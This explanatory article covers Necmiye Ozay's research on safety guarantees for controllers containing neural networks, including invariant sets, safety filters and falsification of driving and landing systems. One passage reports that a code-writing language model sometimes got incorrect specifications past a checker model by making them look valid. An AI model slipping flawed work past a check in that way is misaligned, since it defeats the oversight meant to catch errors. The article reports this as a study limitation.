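# Necmiye Ozay on safety guarantees for controllers containing neural networks

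## The problem of certifying a control loop that contains a neural network

Necmiye Ozay is a control theorist who works on proving that software-controlled machines such as cars, aircraft and robots stay safe. She is a professor of robotics and of electrical and computer engineering, according to the University of Michigan's *Necmiye Ozay*, and in 2025 she became a fellow of the IEEE, the professional body of electrical engineers. Much of her work is in correct-by-construction control, in which an engineer writes down a model of the machine and a requirement, and an algorithm computes a controller that provably meets the requirement. The University of Michigan (2021) called her an early proponent of this approach for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with abrupt switches, as a car with a gearbox does. In the Automotive Research Center's *Necmiye Ozay Advances Frontiers of Algorithm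 Design* (2019), Ozay said she designs "algorithms that can test the correctness or ensure the correctness of other algorithms".

Such methods are hard to apply to a neural network because training sets its many numerical weights, and no engineer writes down the rule that the network follows. Ozay (2021), in *Safe autonomy with imperfect information*, wrote that sensing and learning modules make a machine better informed but can be unreliable, as when a vision algorithm unexpectedly misses an obstacle. Ozay (2023), in *Formal Methods for Cyber-Physical Systems*, added that formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification, "hold the promise to detect and possibly eliminate such problems at design-time".

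Ozay's group received $900,000 of a five-year project, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, to combine control theory with machine learning. In the University of Michigan's *$7.5M MURI to make dynamic AI smarter and safer* (2021), she said that control can show which network architectures could work for a task and which cannot. For example, a controller that parallel parks with partial sensing has to keep track of how far through the manoeuvre it is. A feedforward network cannot do this because it has no memory and computes its output from the current input alone.

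### The loop and the places where a network can sit

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. A few numbers, the state *x*, describe it at one moment: for a car following another, its own speed, the other car's speed and the gap between them. The loop runs in short periods, often a tenth of a second. Sensors take a reading, a perception module turns the reading into an estimate of the state, and a control law turns the estimate into a command *u*, such as a braking force. The plant then moves to a new state, which also depends on the disturbance *d*. A disturbance is an input that the controller does not choose, such as the braking of the car in front, and the analysis assumes that it stays within known bounds. As a formula:

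$$x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t), d(t))$$

The next period starts from *x*(*t*+1), and so on for as long as the machine runs.

A network can handle perception, for instance by estimating the distance to the lane's centre from a camera image. It can be the control law, trained by trial and error or by imitating another controller. It can also replace *F* when nobody has good equations for the plant, so that the controller plans with a learned model of how the state will change.

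Engineers usually judge a neural network by its accuracy on test data, a fixed set of examples not used in training. In a control loop the examples are not fixed, because the network's output affects its next input. If a lane-keeping network's estimate of the car's position is off by ten centimetres, the car steers wrongly, and the next image shows the road from a place where the car should not have been. Careful drivers rarely produce such images, so a test set recorded from their driving contains few of them. Because the loop runs continuously, even a low error rate can produce frequent errors. At ten images a second, a network that is wrong on one image in a thousand makes an error every hundred seconds on average, and the errors may well come in clusters, since one error leads to unfamiliar inputs.

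The harm an error does depends on the rest of the loop. Suppose a network's output is off by at most ε in every period. In a loop where *x*(*t*+1) = 0.5*x*(*t*) + error, a state that starts at zero stays within 2ε of zero. With 1.1 in place of 0.5, a constant error of ε pushes the state more than 1,000ε from zero within fifty periods. The network is equally accurate in both cases, but the second loop is useless, so any guarantee has to be about the whole loop.

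### Safe now and safe forever

The safe set contains the states that the specification allows, but a system in one of those states may already be unable to avoid leaving the set. Suppose a car must keep at least 4 metres from the car ahead. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018), by Glen Chou, Yunus Sahin, Liren Yang, Kwesi Rutledge, Petter Nilsson and Ozay, models a car that weighs 1,462 kilograms and has a top speed of 25 metres per second. Its maximum braking force of 11,482.5 newtons slows it by about 7.85 metres per second every second, so it needs about 40 metres to stop from top speed. If this car is travelling at top speed 20 metres behind a stationary car, its state is still in the safe set, but no command can prevent a collision.

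Two kinds of set help to find such states. The forward reachable set contains every state the system can reach after a given number of steps, from given starting states and under any allowed disturbance. The backward reachable set contains the states from which the plant can be driven into a given target set. Both usually cover a finite number of steps.

A controlled invariant set *S* removes the limit on time. It lies inside the safe set and satisfies this condition, where *U* holds the available commands and *D* the possible disturbances:

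$$\forall x \in S \;\; \exists u \in U \;\; \forall d \in D : \; F(x,u,d) \in S$$

This means that for every state in *S*, some command *u* keeps the next state in *S* whatever the disturbance *d*. The controller has to pick *u* before *d* is known. Chou and colleagues describe the computation as a game between the controller and the disturbance, and the largest controlled invariant set contains exactly the starting states from which the controller can win.

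A short induction extends the guarantee to unlimited time. If the state is in *S* now, some command keeps it in *S* at the next step, where the same condition applies again. In the example of the braking car, let *S* contain the states in which the gap to a stationary car is at least 4 metres plus the distance needed to stop. Under full braking, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the state stays in *S* until the braking car stops, and then no longer changes.

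A reachability computation over five seconds proves safety only for those five seconds. A car travelling at 25 metres per second, 150 metres behind a stationary one, would pass a five-second check even if its controller never braked, because the gap at the end would still be 25 metres. It would break the 4-metre rule less than a second later. A finite computation can prove safety for all time if it also shows that the loop's reachable set at some step lies inside the set where it started, but many benchmark problems do not require this.

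Invariance has its own limitations. Chou and colleagues note that algorithms can approximate the largest controlled invariant set as closely as one likes for simple linear plants; other plants are harder. The proof also applies only to *F* and *D* as written, so if the real car in front brakes harder than *D* allows, the induction fails at that step.

### Analysing the network inside the loop

One way to certify a control loop that contains a neural network is to analyze the network's internals and compute what it does. A verification tool starts with a box of initial states, bounds the commands the network can produce on that box, and uses the plant's equations to compute a shape that contains every possible next state. It then repeats the process from that shape. Exact sets are rarely computable, so the tool deliberately makes each shape too large. If none of the shapes contains an unsafe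 state, the loop is safe for the number of steps computed. If one does, the controller may be unsafe, or the only cause may be the overestimate, which tends to grow with every step.

A yearly friendly competition gives a fair picture of how far this reaches. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran four tools on 12 benchmarks, some of which have several instances with different controllers or starting conditions. Counting their published verdicts gives:

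| Tool | Instances reported | Proved | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

(For one of immrax's two violations, on attitude control, the accompanying text reports a proof instead.)

Most verdicts are conclusive, but the problems are small. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the plants have at most 12 state variables. All four tools prove the cruise control benchmark in under four seconds. Its network has five layers of 20 neurons, and it covers only one event. The lead car, which starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and is moving slightly faster, suddenly slows down, and the two cars must keep a safe distance for the next five seconds.

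For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the initial states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower. CORA proved the CartPole benchmark, in which a cart balances a pole and the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its original size. A spacecraft docking problem with only four state variables remained unsolved for another year. Its simulations look stable, but the set CORA computes grows explosively over the 40 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety rule. Tools can analyse much larger networks in isolation, so the difficulty seems to come from repeatedly passing sets through the network and the plant.

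Training a controller on whole sets of uncertain states can make it faster to verify. On a robot navigation task, CORA verified a controller trained this way in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for a conventionally trained controller of the same size. But on the same benchmarks as in 2025, the tools solved almost the same instances as before, and the main change was that JuliaReach had become faster.

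Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, also reduce the slack by computing sets of states forward from the initial states for most of the horizon and backward from the goal or the unsafe states for the rest. The loop avoids the unsafe states if no forward set touches them and the last forward set contains no state that *may* still run into them. It reaches the goal if the last forward set lies inside a set of states that *must* end up there. The backward sets are harder to compute because a network does not run in reverse. For the "may" sets, the method starts from the whole operating region, solves an optimisation problem to find a smaller box that still contains every relevant state, and repeats with that box. On a six-state model of a rotating aircraft, this shrank the box's volume by a factor of about 200.

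Replacing forward analysis alone with two combined runs does not always save time. On a four-state car model with a 1,000-neuron controller, it cut the time from 2,928 seconds to 793. On an easy four-state problem, the combined runs were several times slower. On the aircraft with the largest network, three layers of 128 neurons, forward analysis took two hours and the combined runs took four, over a horizon of ten steps, or one second of flight.

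Direct analysis can also give guarantees over unlimited time if it uses invariance. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) presents a tool called N³V, which starts from a proof that the plant stays safe forever if its commands meet a certain condition. The tool then checks whether the network's commands meet that condition throughout a region of states, so it doesn't need to compute a long chain of growing sets. For a cruise controller with four layers of 64 neurons, N³V found whole regions where the condition fails. After the network was retrained, N³V certified it everywhere except in a remaining region, which an emergency braking controller can cover.

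### Leaving the network closed

That braking controller is an example of a different strategy. The invariance condition depends on the plant, the commands and the disturbances, but not on the control law. Someone who knows *F* can therefore compute *S* without looking at the controller, whether it is a network of twenty neurons, a network of twenty billion or a human driver, and then check each command before it reaches the plant.

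If the network does the perception, engineers can bound the error in its output and design the rest of the loop to tolerate that much error. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the computer scientist Sayan Mitra and colleagues proved the safety of lane-tracking systems for cars and landing systems for aircraft by guaranteeing the results of the learned perception. Engineers can also simulate the closed loop and search for scenarios in which it fails, but finding none does not prove that the system is safe.

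This strategy does not establish whether the network itself is safe. Direct analysis, when it succeeds, shows that a controller can run safely on its own. A safety filter leaves the controller unchanged and intervenes when needed, and an error bound for a network whose internals have not been analyzed has to come from data. There is often little alternative for today's large networks, because verification tools can only handle networks of limited size.

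Most of Ozay's work on learned components follows this second route. The bibliography *Necmiye Ozay* lists at least 186 papers between 2006 and 2025, and no title from 2012 onwards mentions directly verifying a neural network controller. The titles that mention learned parts are about planning with learned dynamics, planning from images with learned perception modules, and falsifying a vision-based landing system. Titles are weak evidence, but Ozay's own list, the University of Michigan's *Publications*, supports the same conclusion. Its representative recent paper is by Chou and colleagues and treats the controller under test as a black box. Beside it, Ozay refers readers to a 2021 follow-up for systems with learned perception.

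## Filtering the commands of an unverified controller

A safety filter sits between the controller and the plant, passing on provably safe commands and replacing all others. Ozay calls it a supervisor in her papers, and Chou and colleagues liken it to the older simplex architecture. In that architecture, a simple controller with a certified safe range overrides a high-performance controller whose actions put safety at risk. Building a filter requires a controlled invariant set and a rule for checking commands against it.

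### Computing the set

The standard algorithm starts from the whole safe set, *S*₀, and removes states in passes. Each pass keeps only the states from which some command leads back into the current set, whatever the disturbance does:

$$S_{k+1} = \{x \in S_k : \exists u \in U \;\; \forall d \in D, \; F(x,u,d) \in S_k\}$$

When a pass removes nothing, what remains is the largest controlled invariant set.

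Take a car that drives towards a wall at up to 20 metres per second. It can brake at up to 5 m/s² and receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. Its state consists of the distance to the wall, *h*, and the speed, *v*. The safe set is *h* ≥ 0, and there is no disturbance. At 20 metres per second the car covers 1.975 metres in one period even under full braking, so the first pass removes every state at that speed with less distance than that. The second pass raises the limit to 3.9 metres, because from anywhere closer, one period of full braking ends in a state that the first pass removed. After 40 passes, which correspond to four seconds of braking, the limit reaches 40 metres. It then stops rising, because by that time the car has come to a halt. At every speed the limit ends up equal to the stopping distance:

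$$S = \{(h,v) : h \geq v^2/10\}$$

Stopping this algorithm early is dangerous. After 20 passes, the limit at 20 metres per second is only 30 metres, so the set still contains a car that is 35 metres from the wall and certain to hit it.

Most plants are much harder than this one. In *Controlled invariant sets* (2021), Anevlavis, Liu and colleagues, including Ozay, note that the standard algorithm scales badly with the number of state variables and may never finish. When they ran a common toolbox on random problems with seven or more state variables, it still had not finished after several hours, and the set it had computed by then was not invariant.

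Their own method does not need the passes. It applies to linear plants, *x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*) + *Ed*(*t*), and it accepts a state if some fixed plan of commands keeps the plant safe from there. A plan consists of a few one-off commands followed by a short loop that repeats forever. The engineer first adds a feedback term to the command, which turns *A* into a matrix with *A*^ν = 0 for some number ν. After ν steps, the state depends only on the last ν commands and disturbances, so once the commands repeat, the set of reachable states repeats too. A finite list of inequalities is therefore enough to check a plan for all time. The inequalities describe pairs of a state and a plan that keeps the plant safe from it, and *S* contains every state that appears in at least one pair.

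The method handled 200 state variables in under half a second without disturbances, and tests with disturbances went up to 20 variables. On problems with two to six state variables, where the largest invariant set is available for comparison, it recovered at least 91% of that set's volume, and at least 97.9% with longer plans. The method is weaker against larger disturbances because a plan fixed in advance cannot react to them. On a plant with four state variables and commands limited to ±0.5, it found 92% of the largest set when disturbances stayed within ±0.25, but only 10.5% at ±0.30. At ±0.35 it found no invariant set, although one still existed.

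### Checking each command

Given *S*, the commands that the filter allows in state *x* are

$$P(x) = \{u \in U : F(x,u,d) \in S \text{ for all } d \in D\}$$

In each period the filter reads the state and the controller's command. If the command is in *P*(*x*), the filter passes it to the plant unchanged. Otherwise it sends a command from *P*(*x*), usually the one closest to the controller's. Such a command exists whenever *x* is in *S*, by the definition of controlled invariance.

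Every command that reaches the plant is therefore in *P*(*x*), so by the induction in the previous section the state stays in *S*, however the controller computed its command. This would hold even for a neural network that outputs random numbers, or for one that engineers retrain every night. The guarantee covers only safety, so if the network performs poorly, the car may never reach its destination.

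Suppose now that the car is 42.5 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, and the network commands an acceleration of +2 m/s². After 0.1 seconds the car would be 40.49 metres from the wall at 20.2 metres per second. It would need 40.80 metres to stop, so the filter rejects the command. For a general acceleration *a*, the next state is in *S* if

$$42.5 - 2 - 0.005a \;\geq\; \frac{(20 + 0.1a)^2}{10}$$

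This holds for accelerations up to about +1.23 m/s², and the filter sends that value. The car still speeds up because it has 2.5 metres to spare, but doing so uses up the whole margin, so in the next period the filter allows only full braking.

With the plan-based set of Anevlavis and colleagues, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in each period to find the command closest to the controller's, together with a plan that proves the next state is in *S*. The plant never has to follow that plan. They tested such a filter, with an explicitly computed set, on a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor whose reference path ran straight through obstacles. The filter steered the drone around them to its end point, with more aggressive manoeuvres along the way. A second test simulated a ground robot that maps an unknown space with a laser scanner and needs a new set whenever its map grows. The robot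 reached its target without leaving the mapped free space, but the calculation took an average of 2.87 seconds per 0.1-second period, nearly thirty times too slow for a real robot.

### When the state is uncertain

The filter also needs the state as an input. Suppose the distance sensor can be wrong by up to one metre. If it reads 42.5 metres, the true distance is between 41.5 and 43.5 metres, and a command has to be safe for every distance in that range. The shortest distance is the most restrictive, and repeating the calculation with it lowers the acceleration limit from +1.23 to about −1.24 m/s². The car now has to brake, although it could have accelerated with a perfect sensor.

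The problem is worse when the reading is 40.5 metres, because the true distance could be 39.5 metres. No command prevents a crash from that distance, so no command passes the test.

Yang and Ozay (2020), in *Efficient Safety Control Synthesis with Imperfect State Information*, treat the general case. A complete solution tracks every state that is consistent with all readings so far, which usually takes far too much computation. Their main method uses only the latest reading. It computes an invariant set of *readings*. From each reading in the set, some command guarantees that the next reading is also in the set, whichever true state produced the first. This works only if the control can pull the state inwards enough to outweigh the sensor error. Otherwise the set is empty, even when the system is easy to keep safe. Their example is a system that never moves. It has six states in a row, of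 which the last four are safe, and a sensor that can be off by one. If the system starts in any of the last three, it stays safe forever, and a controller that remembers its first reading can establish this. The algorithm returns an empty set because, with only the latest reading, it must allow for the sensor error again in every period.

The car at the wall is the same kind of system if it has no reverse gear. Full braking preserves the metres to spare, *h* − *v*²/10, but cannot add to them. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) illustrates this with two trajectories under maximal braking that start at the same speed and are shifted copies of one parabola.

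Whatever the true distance is, no command is safer than full braking, and if the true state is in *S*, full braking keeps it there. So the filter can brake fully whenever no command passes the worst-case test, and the car will not hit the wall. However, the car may stop up to about two metres short, when the sensor reads a metre too low and the filter allows for another metre.

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, prove a general version of this for a filter that gets its state from a neural perception module. They assume that an attacker can change every value in the sensor's output, such as a pixel's brightness, by up to ε. In each period, a verification tool bounds the network's estimate over all inputs within ε of the one received. The filter widens this range by a bound on the network's error on clean inputs, which engineers need beforehand, to get a box that contains the true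 state. If a command is safe from every state in the box, the filter passes it. Otherwise, it applies the command whose worst case is best. The theorem assumes that near the edge of *S* one direction of control is safer for all the states in the box, as harder braking is for the car. This requires a small enough box, which the filter has to check while running.

In their main test, a simulated aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second and steered by camera images of 8 by 16 pixels. Under attack, it could leave the runway without the filter but stayed on with it, even on a stretch where the box extended beyond the runway's edge. There the filter ordered the sharpest possible right turn, which was the safe direction for every state in the box. The calculation took about 0.03 seconds of each 0.1-second period. This is a good use of verification tools because each period needs only one pass through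 the network. But the proof covers only plants that have a single control input or split into parts that do, and the set comes from a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The perception network must also be open to analysis, although the controller need not be.

Yang and Ozay also tested their filter on a taxiing aircraft, using a classical line-detection algorithm instead of a neural network. They assumed errors of at most 0.02 metres in position and 0.007 radians in heading, which held for most simulated images. Near the centreline, the landing gear hid part of the markings and the error sometimes exceeded the bound, but the aircraft stayed within its limits. Yang and Ozay explain that the system tolerates larger errors in the middle of the set, which is plausible, but the proof as stated does not cover those moments. Their method allows error bounds that vary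 with the state, so a looser bound near the centreline might have extended the proof to cover them. Their related paper, *Safety Control Synthesis for Systems with Missing Measurements*, deals with readings that sometimes fail to arrive, provided that an automaton can describe the pattern of gaps.

### When the disturbance exceeds its bound

A filter also depends on its plant model and disturbance bounds. Engineers often treat the model's errors as disturbances. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this for a Crazyflie in *Opportunistic Safety Outside the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set*. They fitted a linear model to flight data and took the smallest convex set containing its prediction errors as *D*. This set covers the errors in the data, but a gust or a weak battery on another day can produce an error outside it.

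When that happens, the state may leave *S*. Outside the largest invariant set, *P*(*x*) is empty, so an ordinary filter cannot supply a command, although a crash may still be avoidable if the next disturbances are mild. Liu and colleagues, who include Ozay, look for the command that withstands as much disturbance as possible. For a number α between 0 and 1, they split the disturbance into a part from (1−α)*D*, which they treat as if the controller could choose it, and a part from α*D*, which they still assume to be worst-case. The filter finds the largest α for which the current state can still stay safe. α = 1 gives the usual guarantee, while at α = 0 the plant stays safe only if every disturbance happens to help. They treat α as an extra state variable that never changes, so a single run of the standard algorithm covers all its values.

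In a cruise control simulation, Liu and colleagues started the car outside *S* and made the random disturbances up to 5% larger than the design assumed. Their filter kept the car safe in some runs, while an ordinary filter and a rival method that delays violations for as long as possible failed in every run. In the drone experiment, both the new filter and the ordinary one worked at first. After the researchers added noise to the position and velocity readings, only the ordinary filter let the drone enter the forbidden area. Part of the difference may come from the fallback. Whenever a filter could not produce a command, control went back to the unfiltered controller, which was sometimes steering for waypoints inside the forbidden area. A filter that withstands 60% of *D* gives no guarantee against the rest of *D*.

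### Replacing the certified controller with a network

A filter that solves an optimisation problem in every period needs a fast computer. One alternative is to train a network on the contents of the certified sets and leave out the optimisation, which Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) tried in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*. They built on a certified controller from 2024 by Mohamed Serry, Liren Yang, Ozay and Jun Liu, which steers a vehicle past obstacles to a target. Its design computes a chain of backward reachable sets along a planned trajectory, beginning at the target. From every state in one set, some command leads into the next set on the way to the target despite the disturbance. The certified controller searches for such a command at each step.

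Xu and colleagues, working without Ozay, sampled 100 states from each set and trained a small network to drive them towards the centre of the next one. They tested it on a simulated car with three state variables and three obstacles. For each of three planned trajectories they ran 1,000 simulations, with random disturbances up to three times as large as the stated bound, and every run reached the target safely. When they enlarged the starting set by 10%, 20% and 30%, all 1,000 runs succeeded each time. From one starting point outside the original set, the network reached the target, while the certified controller could not find any command.

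But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the network has no proof of safety, inside the sets or outside them, and that verification tools cannot handle enough time steps to supply one. They offer a statistical guarantee of 99.9% instead. If 1,001 runs come from the same random process, the chance that the last one is the only failure is at most 1 in 1,001. This guarantee does not cover an adversary who picks the worst disturbance, or a road where the disturbances follow another distribution. The certified controller's guarantee covers every disturbance within the bound, but only from states inside its sets.

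While the state is in the chain of sets, a filter can check whether the network's command leads into the next set and search for another command only if it does not. The proof then holds inside the sets, but outside them the network controls the system without one.

### A language model that writes the specification

The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) also recommends using a certified filter to screen every command from a language model that controls a machine before the command reaches the motors. It finds the best balance between capability and guarantees when the language model only adjusts the parameters of an already certified controller.

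*LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025), which Ozay co-wrote, uses language models to specify the task rather than to choose commands. A user describes a task in English, such as driving to a target past certain obstacles. One language model turns the description into code that lists the boundaries, the start, the target and the obstacles. A second compares the code with the description and sends it back if they differ. Then Dionysos, an open-source control tool, divides the plant's states into a finite grid, works out which cells each command can lead to, and computes a controller that provably reaches the target and avoids the obstacles.

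They tested this on 20 environments, each described in three ways. When the language model solved the task directly, it got 7 of the 60 cases right. The number rose to 34 when the first language model wrote code for Dionysos, and to 39 when the second one checked that code. The checker also blocked most of the wrong specifications. The language model was GPT-4o, which is several generations old, so current models would probably do much better.

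A better language model would still leave a gap in the proof. Bayat and colleagues allowed only two rounds of correction because in longer exchanges the code-writing model sometimes got incorrect code past the checker by making it look valid. They acknowledge that the method as a whole lacks formal guarantees. Dionysos proves that the vehicle avoids the obstacles listed in the code. If the language model has put one in the wrong place, the vehicle can hit the real obstacle even though the proof is correct.

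## Searching for scenarios in which the system fails

A filter can keep a bad controller safe, but engineers also want to know where the controller goes wrong so they can repair it. Falsification is a search for a starting state and disturbances that make a system violate its specification. The search only requires running the system, usually in a simulator, so it works even with networks too large for verification tools.

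### Failures that a better controller would have avoided

The specification "do not crash" is trivial to falsify. If a slow car cuts in just ahead of a fast one, they collide whatever the fast car's controller does, so the engineer learns nothing about the controller. Ruling out close cut-ins by hand would help, but it is hard to say in advance how close a cut-in must be to make a collision unavoidable.

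Chou and colleagues settle this with a controlled invariant set *S*. They call a failure interesting if some controller could have avoided it from the same start under the same disturbances. Any failure that starts in *S* is interesting by definition. The hardest starts should lie on the boundary of *S*, where few commands are safe, so they sample there. In their examples *S* is a union of polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces. The sampler fixes all state variables but one, computes the range of the remaining variable within each polyhedron, and keeps each end of that range unless it lies inside another polyhedron.

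To choose the disturbances, they solve what they call the dual game, in which the disturbance wins by forcing the plant into the unsafe set. The computation starts from the unsafe states, *L*₀, and works backwards:

$$L_{k+1} = \{x : \exists d \in D \;\; \forall u \in U, \; F(x,u,d) \in L_k\}$$

From a state in *L*₁, some disturbance makes the next state unsafe whatever command the controller gives. From a state in *L*₂, disturbances can force the system into an unsafe state in two steps, and so on. The union of these sets is a backward reachable set of the unsafe states, and every controller fails from any state in it if the disturbances follow the computed strategy.

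No state in *S* belongs to this losing set, so a search that starts on the boundary of *S* needs another way to choose disturbances until the controller makes a serious mistake. Chou and colleagues enclose the safe set in the smallest possible ellipsoid and pick the disturbance that pushes the state furthest outwards. If the state enters the losing set, the search switches to the dual strategy, which guarantees failure.

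### Cruise control, lane keeping and Comma AI

They tested nine cruise controllers of three classical types. A proportional controller sets the force in proportion to the difference between the actual and the target speed. A proportional-integral (PI) controller also reacts to this difference accumulated over time, and a predictive controller optimises the next few steps in every period. The car had to stay at least 4 metres and 1.7 seconds behind the car in front. They ran the same test on the cruise control code of Comma AI, a start-up that publishes its driving software. The table gives the share of starts on the boundary of *S* that led to a violation, with the share for starts in the interior in brackets.

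| Controller | No disturbance search | Dual game | Lead car brakes | Lead car approaches 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest proportional | 43% (41%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 41% (29%) |
| Best PI | 31% (42%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 36% (45%) |
| Predictive, 20 steps ahead | 14% (15%) | 15% (20%) | 29% (25%) | 11% (12%) |
| Comma AI | 44% (15%) | 48% (29%) | 48% (29%) | 56% (43%) |

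Some violations are not crashes. When the lead car braked as hard as the disturbance bound allowed, the weakest proportional controller crashed from every boundary start, and the predictive one crashed from 13% of them. That braking was only 0.97 m/s², which is gentle for a real car. This simple braking pattern caused at least as many violations as the dual game for all nine controllers. One reason may be that the dual strategy picks any winning disturbance, even if it is not aggressive.

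Boundary starts were not always harder than interior ones. Chou and colleagues explain that a car starting from the interior has a larger gap, so its controller speeds up towards 20 metres per second. If the lead car is slow or braking, the gap then closes while the car is already fast, and the state reaches the boundary at one of its more difficult points. They conclude that boundary starts expose immediate failures, while persistent disturbances expose those that develop later. Their results only partly support this, because boundary starts should have been clearly harder when the lead car sped up, but they were harder for only four of the nine controllers and easier for another four.

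Comma AI's code never caused a crash in the cruise control tests, but it often followed too closely. When the lead car braked, the gap fell below 4 metres in 43% of the runs that started on the boundary, even though the code contains a soft constraint against this.

The lane-keeping test covered only part of Comma AI's software. The lane keeper was a PI controller, not a neural network, and the researchers gave it the exact shape of the next 50 metres of road, as if the vision system made no errors. In runs that started at the boundary, it left the lane 1% to 4% of the time but broke limits on comfort, such as sideways speed, at least 97% of the time. The researchers had changed one equation in the code before getting these results. The original version left the lane in 1% of runs without a disturbance search and in all of them with the ellipsoid method and the dual game. The result evidently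 depends on how they connected the code to their simplified car as well as on the code itself, and they warn that it may not reflect performance on the road. When they put a filter built from *S* around either version, it kept the car in its lane in the cases they show.

Testing a controller without searching for disturbances that make it fail can be misleading. One of their own lane-keeping controllers, a predictive controller that looked two steps ahead, had no violations in tests without such a search, but it left the lane every time when the road's curves were chosen to make it fail.

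For comparison, Chou and colleagues used S-TaLiRo, a tool that treats the whole loop as a black box and searches by random variation. In 100 attempts of up to 100 simulations each, it found violations by Comma AI's cruise control 68 times, but only 51 of those attempts started in *S*. The other 17 failures may have been unavoidable. However, black-box tools can handle richer specifications and plants without a usable model, and Chou and colleagues suggest starting their searches from boundary states.

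### Using the plant model when sensing is imperfect

Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, add sensor errors to the search. In a gray-box system, the engineer has a model of the plant, but the controller is complex or unknown. The algorithm can query the controller by giving it a sensor reading and recording the command. The algorithm requires a controller without memory, such as a feedforward network.

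Yang and Ozay alternate between using the plant model and making single queries to the controller. They do this because computing all states from which this particular controller can fail would require inverting it, which is impractical for most networks. Let *X*ₖ be a set of states from which they already know how to cause a failure, starting with states from the losing set of the dual game.

1. Find a reading *y* such that, for every possible command, some true state consistent with *y* and some disturbance lead into *X*ₖ. This step does not involve the controller.
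2. Query the controller at *y*.
3. Let *X*ₖ₊₁ contain every state consistent with *y* from which the controller's command and some disturbance lead into *X*ₖ.
4. Repeat until the set contains an allowed starting state, then run the scenario forwards with the chosen readings.

In one example, a vehicle moves towards an obstacle 14 units wide and can steer sideways by 1.2 units per step. Its sideways position reading can be off by up to one unit. The controller steers left if the reading is at most 10, which is the middle of the obstacle, and right otherwise. At a reading of 10, the true position is between 9 and 11. Steering left may therefore move the vehicle from 11 to 9.8, and steering right may move it from 9 to 10.2, so either command can leave it near the middle of the obstacle. The query returns "left", so the algorithm keeps the true positions from which steering left leads to a collision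 and works backwards from them. In the resulting scenario, the vehicle zigzags in front of the obstacle until it is too late to get around it.

Random sensor errors rarely cause such a failure, because they would have to be in a harmful direction at critical moments. The algorithm uses the plant model to identify which readings matter and queries the controller only at those readings. Its set computations take no longer for a larger controller. With a neural network as the controller, it found a 14-step failure in about 21 seconds, while S-TaLiRo found none in 1,000 iterations over 1.6 hours. Yang and Ozay point out that the comparison is unfair because S-TaLiRo searches without the plant model, which is harder.

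On 18 randomly generated problems with up to ten state variables, the algorithm found a failure from an allowed starting state in 11. In the other seven, it found one only from a state outside the allowed set. When Yang and Ozay ran ten random simulations from each of the 11 allowed starting states, only 4 of the 110 runs failed.

Yang and Ozay's most practical example involves two self-driving cars that approach an intersection without communicating. Dozens of random simulations produced no violation, but the algorithm found a collision in which the cars have identical positions and speeds, but each car's readings indicate that it has priority, so both accelerate. The simplified plant model leaves out the drag term that grows with the square of speed, and the algorithm allows for any value of that term within bounds. They prove that under such bounds, a failure of the simplified plant is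 also a failure of the more detailed one.

A camera makes the search much larger. In a test with the driving simulator Carla, a neural network steered a car around a stationary truck using images of 3,072 numbers each. Yang and Ozay gave the network images taken from slightly shifted positions and searched over the shifts instead of the pixels, which reduced each reading to two numbers. The sideways shift was at most 0.17, in a model where the forbidden area around the truck is 3 wide. The algorithm took about 41 seconds to find a 28-step scenario that ends with the car in the forbidden area. The network had learned by imitating a predictive controller that passes the truck on either side, so its output changes sharply near the middle, and small shifts there are enough to cause a failure.

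These shifted images are realistic, but proving that ordinary image noise could produce them requires a Lipschitz constant for the camera, a limit on how fast the image can change as the car moves. Yang and Ozay acknowledge that real cameras rarely have one. More recently, in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) treated the search for failures as a motion-planning problem. Their method found failures in an obstacle-avoiding car with a neural network controller, and it can work without any knowledge of the system.

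### A vision-based landing system

Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, including Ozay, tested a more complete system in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023). A simulated Beechcraft Baron 58, a small twin-engined aircraft, lands at Ann Arbor's airport using a camera. A neural network, fine-tuned on 450 hand-labelled images, finds the runway. Classical algorithms then match it to reference images and compute the aircraft's position, and PI controllers fly the approach. The specification limits the forward, sideways and vertical speeds and the deviations from the runway's centreline and the glide path. The tests covered the last 800 metres, without wind.

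The search tool, Breach, used a flight simulator and did not use an invariant set. Shoouri and colleagues first gave the controllers the true state and let Breach add errors to one variable at a time, over wider and wider ranges, until it found a violation. The system tolerated errors of up to 6.5 metres in sideways position, 2.5 degrees in heading and 16% in height. The vision system's errors were smaller than these limits, averaging 0.28 metres sideways, and a landing using the vision system met the whole specification. But Breach tried only five samples per range, and vision errors affect several variables at once.

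They then started the aircraft from a grid of 441 positions, up to 10 metres from the glide path in each direction. When the controller used the true state, the aircraft met the specification from deviations of −6 to +7 metres sideways and −9 to +8 metres vertically. With vision, the ranges shrank to −4 to +6 metres sideways and −7 to +6 metres vertically, an area about 40% smaller, and safe and failing starts were mixed near the edges. In some failures, the aircraft swung so strongly that the runway left the camera's view and the position estimate failed. A test on recorded images would not have revealed this problem. The study did not determine how many failures began in perception and how many in control.

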